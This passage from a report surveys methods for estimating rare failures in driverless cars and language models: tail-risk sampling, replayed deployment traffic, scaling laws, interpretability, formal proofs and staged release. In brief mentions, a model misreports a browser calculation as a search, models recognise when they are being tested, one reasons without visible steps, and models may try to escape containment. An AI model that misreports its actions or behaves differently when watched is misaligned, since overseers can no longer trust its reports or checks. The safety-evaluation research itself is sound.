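The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. Their method needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision as more than 20 million ordinary tests for each. The study's largest claimed acceleration, about 100,000 times, comes from this comparison. However, the track tests used simplified models of human drivers. The simulator also sent the positions of the virtual vehicles to the car by radio, so the tests covered the car's decisions and steering but not whether its cameras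 would have detected the other vehicles.

Feng and colleagues checked the highway result against the same simulator without the hostile manoeuvres. They ran 234 million of these tests, or about 37 crashes at the reported rate. The agreement between the two results is good evidence that the reweighting worked. It is much weaker evidence about real roads, because they did not compare the simulated crash rate with crash records for the same car, and the simulator varied the traffic and road layout but not, for example, the weather.

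Simulation also helps assessors interpret data from real roads. When a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the record does not show whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how researchers reconstruct the next few seconds without the intervention, sometimes including changed reactions from other road users. In their invented example log, the monitor intervenes three times, each with about three seconds left before contact. The reconstruction classes the first two as necessary and the third as a false alarm. These classifications let assessors learn from close calls, which are far more common than crashes, but Salako and Muhammad caution that they depend on the model and may not be definitive.

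### Rare answers to the same prompt

Because language models sample their answers at random, one refusal does not show that a model will always refuse the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request.

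To reduce the number of answers needed, the researchers applied importance sampling to the model. They changed its internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If the original model gives an answer once in a million attempts and the altered model gives it once in a thousand, each occurrence from the altered model counts as one thousandth of an answer. This method generally matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

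That comparison covers only harmful answers common enough to appear in 10,000 attempts. One estimate, for a request to the model Phi-4, was 5 in a trillion, too low to check by sampling. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a close paraphrase. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for one rewording of that request. This was the worst of 25 rewordings, so the typical change is smaller, but users will word their requests in many ways.

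In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small models produce a rare output across a whole distribution of prompts. One method searched for inputs that produced the output, then reweighted the results to correct for oversampling those inputs. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activity. Both methods gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and the search method did better than extrapolation.

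Extrapolating from a model's internal activity can estimate very low probabilities, but it depends on statistical assumptions. One method splits the activity for each input into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. This is valid if the parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, points out that the method guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated. They can still be related in more complicated ways, which biases the estimate.

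The assumed mix of prompts matters as much in testing a language model as how often other vehicles cut in does in testing a car. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts.

### Accelerated prompt stress testing

A simpler method is to repeat each prompt many times and count the failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, by Keita Broadwater, applied it to 90 prompts in 18 categories of risk. The method is named after stress tests that expose electronics to heat. Its equivalent of heat is the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's answers are.

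Two of the four models, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B, had scored 0.978 and 0.989 on a conventional safety test with three answers per prompt. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides such differences. Repetition reveals prompts that fail only occasionally, but it can't explain the gap between the two tests, because the average failure rate should be about the same with 3 answers as with 100. The conventional test gave half marks to answers that were neither refusals nor clearly harmful. Applying that rule to the longer test gives Gemma a score of about 0.88, still well below 0.978, so something other than the number of repetitions probably differed.

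The ratio of the models' failure rates also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS when incoherent answers counted, 11 times as often when they did not, and 4 times as often when only harmful answers counted.

Raising the temperature did not reliably speed up the discovery of failures. In a preliminary test of Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at the lowest setting to 7.6% at the highest. In the main comparison, the failure rate hardly changed for three models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS as the temperature rose. Testers therefore cannot convert results at a high temperature into a larger number of ordinary requests, as engineers convert hours in an oven into a longer period of normal use. The method directly estimates failures per request for the chosen prompts, which is useful even without acceleration.

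### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The highest failure probabilities among a small sample of prompts can indicate the highest failure probability in a much larger sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made such estimates by measuring each prompt's failure probability and extrapolating from the highest values.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes a failure once in 10,000 attempts, a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000, or 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it falls by the same fraction each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

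| Prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2% |

The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect such a line in many cases. The forecast is sensitive to small errors because it rests on so few prompts. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had failed once in 2,000 attempts instead of once in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.6% instead of 2%.

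Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the value for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some misses were much larger, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted the whole sample had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

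Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test, which looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer, was off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The longest extrapolations in the study covered three orders of magnitude. The estimates are accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear at scale, but hardly accurate enough to support a precise failure rate.

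The study drew its test prompts and "deployment" prompts from the same source and did not examine changes in what users ask. Angell and colleagues also reported accurate forecasts of this kind, but their test was much easier. They split 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, so the checking set was little more than twice as large as the fitting set and would have contained rewordings of the same requests.

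### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use has a sample of real prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes random conversations with the old model, cuts each off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of failure, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, the same graders examine real traffic.

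Replayed conversations use real prompts, so the new model has few signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and almost all conventional evaluations as tests.

The table compares some forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the later results, in failures per 100,000 replies:

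| Kind of failure | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. Replay was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

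For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's failure rates would continue. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed substantially. Those 11 kinds matter most for a release decision, but a developer does not know in advance which rates will change.

Timing also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. The team had not yet looked at the outcomes, so the second set was still a fair test of the method, but it came too late to inform the release. The forecasts registered before release did not significantly outperform either alternative.

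The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

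Agents are harder to replay, because their actions change files, databases and other people's inboxes. For its coding agents, OpenAI had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this model the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without this information. But the judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots.

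*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar approach for customer-service agents. Developers could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and they caught failed tool calls before any customer saw them. They replaced tools that change data with imitations, which left delays, stored data and side effects untested. For the email agent, an imitation "send" function would record an attempt to send an unauthorised message, but it would not show whether a slow mail server leads the agent to send an authorised message twice.

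Outsiders rarely have access to a developer's private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

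### Checking the simulator and the fitted curve

Comparing an accelerated estimate with ordinary sampling in the same simulator, as Feng and colleagues did, checks the calculation but not the simulator's realism. A better check is to simulate a system that already has a record of use. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations, so the prompts and model matched those behind the recorded rates, and any large difference from those rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the worst errors, and if it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspected a difference between their test software and the software that serves users, and they have since corrected it.

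Makers of driverless cars could test a simulator by simulating roads that their present software has already driven, then comparing the simulated hard braking and near misses with those recorded on the road. Agreement on near misses would support a simulated crash rate only if near misses turn into crashes about as often in the simulator as on the road.

Testers can check a fitted curve by forecasting the result for a larger sample and then running it, as Jones and colleagues did. Beyond the largest sample they can run, they have to assume the curve continues. This assumption can fail because a fault triggered only by one unusual phrase may not show up in the ten worst prompts of a sample without that phrase. Testers can also repeat the forecast with several plausible mixes of prompts and report the range of results.

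All these checks become harder as failures become rarer, because confirming a simulated failure rate from real use takes as many tasks as measuring the rate without the simulator.

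## Drawing conclusions about conditions nobody tested

Even a good simulator leaves out some situations, and an assessor still has to judge how the system will behave in them. Engineers can judge how hot metal will behave at temperatures they haven't tested because a physical law connects those temperatures with the ones they have. For learned systems, researchers have proposed several substitutes for such a law: the regular fall in error as models grow, profiles of a model's abilities, analysis of its internal workings, and mathematical proof.

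### Scaling laws

When developers train a series of larger and larger language models, the average error falls along a smooth curve, which they call a scaling law. The error, or loss, depends on how much probability a model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. It is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by that probability, averaged over a large body of text. A common form of the law is:

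loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computing used in training. E is the loss that would remain however large C became, since nobody can always guess the next word. The rest of the loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−b). Developers find E, a and b by fitting the curve to the losses of small models.

Suppose E is 1.7, b is 0.05 and a small model has a loss of 2.70, so more computing can remove at most 1.00 of the loss. Ten times as much computing reduces that part to 0.89. Using 10,000 times as much reduces it to 0.63, for a total loss of 2.33, and raises the typical probability the model gives to the right piece of text from about 7% to about 10%.

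Such forecasts can be very accurate. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming benchmark. Other abilities were harder to predict. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of whether it paid off. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

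Abilities can change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, partly because many tasks need a long series of correct steps. If accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95% and then to 99%, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error goes from 0.5% to 8% and then to 61%. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also point out that scaling laws for benchmark scores flatten out near 100% and shift with the mix of easy and hard questions.

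Rare failures barely affect a model's average loss. Suppose one word in a million decides whether an agent forwards a confidential file. If the model's probability for the right word there drops from 99.99% to 1%, the loss on that word rises by about 4.6, but the average rises by only 0.0000046, which is too small for a developer to notice in a loss curve.

Scaling laws also provide the wrong kind of extrapolation for a release decision. They use results from small models to predict how larger ones will perform on the same kind of text, but the assessor needs to predict how one finished model will behave in different situations. Developers also train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which can change its behaviour in ways that a law fitted to the earlier training does not cover.

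### Matching abilities to demands

A model's average score is a poor predictor of its performance on any single task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition gives the same forecast for a very easy problem as for a very hard one. They propose rating question difficulty and model ability on the same scales, so that a tester can compare the two before running the model.

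Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A 19th rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

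A language model applied the ratings to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked some of its ratings against human ratings. They then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

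For more exact forecasts, the researchers trained a simple program on the 19 ratings to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a program that used numerical summaries of the question's words and with a language model trained on the full text of the questions. The table gives the chance that each method would rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

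| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings had no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they held up better on unfamiliar ones. This is encouraging because developers need to forecast unfamiliar tasks before release. However, when whole benchmarks were new, the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Current frontier models are closer to o1 than to GPT-4o in how they reason. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the data and a shortage of very hard questions. They expect broader data to restore the accuracy, but had not yet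 shown that it does.

A developer could use such forecasts to decide which tasks to withhold from a model. Suppose the email agent fails on 2 in 10,000 tasks, and the developer instead sends a person the tenth of tasks with the highest forecast risk. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a predictor with a figure of 0.84 would catch about 55% of the failures. The agent would then fail on about 1 in 10,000 of the tasks it kept. A predictor with a figure of 0.75 would catch about 37% of the failures, and the agent would fail on 1.4 in 10,000 of the tasks it kept.

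It is harder to prove in advance that the rate is so low. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by about 1 percentage point on average on familiar tasks, and by about 4 on new benchmarks. Those errors are small for a forecast of 80% or 90%, but 1 percentage point is a hundred times the failure rate that the email agent's developer wants to claim.

The scales also measure only a model's abilities, not its tendencies. Forwarding a contract without permission takes little ability, so a profile gives no reason to expect the agent to refrain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others add scales for such tendencies, and acknowledge that their questions included few tasks for agents. A later project, *Scales++* (2025), reused 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions and so reduce computation.

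### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could in principle give assessors the kind of knowledge about failure mechanisms that hardware engineers already have. Its most ambitious aim is to explain all the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

The largest teams have turned away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team followed, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production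 monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do the translation. At each point in a text, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe this list in words and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the more the description must have captured. After training, the descriptions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

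The method found a fault before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a question in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's first language, which led the team to faulty training data. Someone had translated the prompts in that data into English but left the replies in other languages. Ordinary tests could have revealed the Russian replies, but tracing them to their source would have been harder. Once the team knew the cause, it could expect the same fault in the other languages in that data, even without testing them.

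However, the descriptions sometimes include false details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, so the researchers look for claims that recur at several neighbouring points. They have no true answer to compare with when judging whether a model believes it is being tested, so they can only check whether signs of this belief appear when expected. The signs did appear more often in evaluations than in real traffic, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic.

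Looking inside a model can also correct a misleading test result. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, then confirm that it can no longer answer questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models trained this way. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An assessor who saw only the low test scores might conclude that the model was safe under any prompt. On a different task, detecting harmful text, the neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples.

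Some researchers are more hopeful that a full account is possible. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In his view, early networks looked tangled mostly because of design problems that later networks have largely fixed. He offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to predict how often billions of them together will produce an unauthorised email, much as knowing every component on a circuit board does not give the failure rate of the program running on it.

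The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, is working on that missing step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to record the structure that a model acquires during training, use it to build an estimator of the model's behaviour, and combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The calculation would not need any examples of the failure. Of the current proposals, this comes closest to doing for a model what the Arrhenius equation does for a circuit. However, Winer calls it a hoped-for pipeline, and several of its ingredients do not exist yet. Here too, the answer would be wrong if the operational profile used to describe the inputs were wrong.

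For now, internal evidence is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that their tool helped automated auditors find the cause of bad behaviour in a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Accidental faults may look different inside the model, and nobody knows what share of them the auditors would find. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The need for these techniques is nonetheless growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an outside reader to check.

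### Proof for code and for small networks

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought of, so it does not depend on continuity or a representative sample. For the email agent, a programmer might prove that no message goes to an address outside an approved list. The proof would show that all outgoing mail passes through one function, and that this function blocks messages to any other address. The rule would then hold whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker is influencing it.

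Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with relying on proofs. A proof may contain a mistake, and then it provides no information about the failure rate. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem. The deeper problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and software has no safety margin to cover what the description leaves out. In the example, the description might omit that the agent can create a forwarding rule on the mail server, which would send messages out by another route.

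In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time. Proofs have since come to require much less work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). The properties are narrow. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it does not show that the programs give the right answers.

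Proofs about neural networks are possible too, if the networks are small. Suppose a network takes two sensor readings, x and y, and a car brakes whenever the output z is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

z = 1 + 2h₁ − h₂

An engineer wants to verify that the car brakes whenever x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. In that region x + y − 1 is at most −0.1, so h₁ is zero. The difference x − y lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so h₂ does as well, and z lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The car therefore brakes at every one of the infinitely many points in the region, with no gaps where it might suddenly fail to brake.

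In larger networks, these ranges widen with each layer until they are too wide to prove anything. A more exact method has to consider which units are switched on. Since each unit can be on or off, 300 units have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Some methods can rule out most of these without trying them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A frontier model is far larger, and its inputs are harder to describe. The aircraft networks took a handful of numbers, such as distance and speed, but there is no formula for "all images that contain a pedestrian". Engineers can usually prove only that slight changes to a given photograph will not alter the answer.

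### The missing definition of harm

A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "harmless". The same explanation of how a poison works may help a nurse or a murderer. A programmer could prove that a model never outputs any of 500 forbidden phrases, but the model could still give harmful instructions in other words. If the programmer instead defined harm as whatever a second model scores above 0.9, a proof would show only that the first model's outputs never score above 0.9, and the second model's mistakes would become part of the definition. For the email agent, "without the user's authority" is also hard to define exactly, because authority depends on what the user meant.

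Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI think that developers can avoid much of this by working in limited settings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework with a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which effects in it are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system's behaviour meets the specification. The guarantee may be a probability, so the world model can include uncertainty. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance where a single failure could be catastrophic, and that AI can help write the models and proofs. In a power grid, for example, developers could specify limits on voltage and temperature without having to define harm in general, and a verifier could reject any action that might exceed those limits.

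Critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can at best guarantee an approximation of the physical world. For some of the most serious risks, such as an engineered disease, the model would have to cover human biology and behaviour in more detail than anyone can measure. Making proofs easier to produce does not answer this objection. Littlewood and Strigini made essentially the same one three decades earlier. It is strongest for general-purpose assistants, whose surroundings include everything people may ask about. It is much weaker for a power grid, because engineers already have good models and can add safety margins for voltage and heat.

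### Grounds for a strong prior

Proof is the best candidate for justifying the high prior confidence that would shorten statistical testing, because it can support a belief that some part of the system has no relevant faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show why such a belief is so useful. If P is the probability that software is free of faults, and q is its chance of failing on each demand if it is not, then the chance of surviving n demands without a failure is:

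P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With P at 90% and q at 1 in 100,000, the software has about a 90% chance of surviving either a million or a billion demands. If P is zero, its chance of surviving even a million is about 1 in 22,000.

Rushby and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate P for aircraft software. Certifiers could estimate how many of 100 systems that met a standard would ever fail, or researchers could count how many such systems have been in long use without failing. These methods might justify a high P for the code that enforces the email agent's address list, especially if the code has been proved correct, but they cannot justify one for the model. Frontier models make many kinds of mistakes, so a P above zero for "no unauthorised actions of any sort" would be hard to defend.

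The assessor could still hold a prior that the model's failure rate is merely low, and other kinds of evidence might help here. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to meet or miss its target, and an audit of the model's internal workings finds nothing wrong. If good agents always pass, the audit has to catch at least 8 in 9 bad ones to raise her confidence to 90%. If she started at 10%, it would have to catch about 99%. An agent that misreads 1 email in 5,000 is also bad, even if it has no hidden plan for an auditor to recognise. No published audit has a known detection rate for faults that slight, and ability forecasts are much too imprecise to reveal them.

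The developer can sometimes reduce the uncertainty by changing the design. If the agent must ask the user to confirm every message to a new recipient, code can enforce part of what "unauthorised" means, and a proof can cover that part. Some of the remaining uncertainty is then about users, who may click "confirm" without reading the message.

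## Staged release

A developer cannot measure how often users will click "confirm" without reading until some of them have the system. She can release it to a few users first, then admit more if the results are good. An email agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of completing a 500-task trial without failing, but it would fail about 10,000 times a day in a service handling 100 million daily tasks. The developer can therefore justify a small trial long before she can justify the full service, and a trial without failures is some evidence that a slightly larger one is justified.

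### From test flights to a fleet

Aircraft regulators may already reason in this way, according to Rushby and colleagues. The rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the life of all aircraft of one type, which may mean 100 million flights or more. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights when Rushby and colleagues wrote. Only about 1,000 test flights take place before certification, far too few to support a claim about the type's whole life. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in roughly the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. The record of those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

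Suppose the certifiers are 90% confident, before any flights, that the software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. Ten aircraft making four flights a day will fly about 7,300 times in six months. After 1,000 clean test flights, the chance that the software causes no catastrophe in those six months is at least 93%. If those flights are also clean, the record grows to 8,300 flights, and a fleet of 50 aircraft can then fly for another six months with at least a 94% chance of no catastrophe.

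The test flights raised the certifiers' confidence by only three percentage points, and a regulator who started at 50% confidence could not have approved the same schedule.

### The confidence horizon

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how quickly use can grow. Their method is another form of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only P, her prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it has then run for some time without a mishap, the chance that it runs k times as long again without one is:

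[P + (1 − P) × x^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period. The assessor does not know x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. A very bad system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably survive the next period too, so the worst case lies between them. With P at 92% and k at 5, the worst value of x is about 0.69 and the result is 95%. In this example the record supports future use equal to five times the past use, an amount Bishop and colleagues call the confidence horizon.

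The next table shows how much prior confidence an assessor needs to be 95% sure that the next period will be free of mishaps:

| Length of the next period | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 4% of the clean record | 7% |
| 20% of the clean record | 50% |
| The same as the clean record | 82% |
| 5 times the clean record | 92% |
| 100 times the clean record | 95% |

In the last row the clean record adds almost nothing, because the assessor must start with 95% confidence. The record helps much more when the release proceeds in small steps. Suppose the email agent has completed 1,000 tasks without writing to anyone outside its list of approved addresses, and the developer wants to reach 100,000 tasks and be 95% confident at each step. She needs three steps if her prior confidence is 92%, seven if it is 82%, and 26 if it is 50%.

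### A rollout schedule for test cars

Nobody expects a driverless car to be free of faults, so Bishop and colleagues replace "no faults" with a very low accident rate. In their example, each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, and the developer is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. She wants a 90% chance of no accident during each step, which allows each step to cover three times the distance driven so far.

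| Month | Cars | Clean record at the start | Further driving it supports | Driving planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | None | 10,000 km |
| 2 | 3 | 10,000 km | 30,000 km | 30,000 km |
| 3 | 9 | 40,000 km | 120,000 km | 90,000 km |
| 4 onwards | 9 | 130,000 km | 390,000 km | 90,000 km a month |

If the fleet stays at nine cars after the third month, the record supports another 4.3 months of driving. The first month has no earlier record to support it, so it depends entirely on the 80%. A human safety driver would be sensible that month. The calculation is reliable for about the first million kilometres, over which a car that just meets the target has a 1% chance of an accident. Beyond that distance, the developer can no longer ignore the risk from a car that meets the target.

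A growing fleet uses up its confidence horizon faster than a fleet of fixed size. Bishop and colleagues also consider vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine, where the horizon is five times the past use. Five vehicles that run for two years accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which supports 600 more, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month afterwards keeps the horizon above 15 months.

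Software can spread much faster than trucks. If use of a service doubles every month, the horizon doubles too, but users would reach the end of any given horizon in half the time. A horizon of five times the past use therefore lasts about two and a half months, no matter how long the clean record is. A developer who wants more warning has to limit the number of users.

Like the 3/n rule, the method works only if the system and the mix of situations it encounters stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn that one test car cannot sample every region where the later fleet will drive, and that driving safely through the summer is weak evidence of safety in winter. Frequent updates also invalidate the calculation, unless the developer can show that each one leaves the system at least as safe as before.

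With this method, a single failure destroys all the confidence built up so far. That is reasonable when a car that should go 100 million kilometres between accidents has one in the first 100,000, but less so later, because even a good fleet will eventually have an accident. For the email agent, the method suits only failures that should never occur in early use, such as writing to an outsider. If the developer expects a few misfiled messages in every thousand, she should count them and estimate the rate instead.

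### GPT-2 and the first staged releases

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the May version's text. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

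At each stage, OpenAI released a larger model rather than giving more people access to the same one. A clean record for the small version was weak evidence about the full one, because the fear was that a more capable model would be more useful to spammers. OpenAI also could not observe most of the use, since anyone could download the published versions and run them privately. It did not fully control the schedule either, as two researchers at Brown University published their own full-size model in August, three months before OpenAI released its version.

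### The stages for frontier models

Developers now mostly keep the model on their own computers and widen access to it. Four stages are common, though not every model goes through all of them:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained research | Researchers and automated training programs | A closed computer environment | Its abilities, and whether it tries to get out |
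| Staff use | The developer's employees | The internet, source code, internal messages | How it behaves in real work |
| Selected partners | Vetted outside organisations | The partners' own systems | How it performs in specialised work elsewhere |
| General access | The public | Whatever users connect it to | Misuse, and failures too rare to appear earlier |

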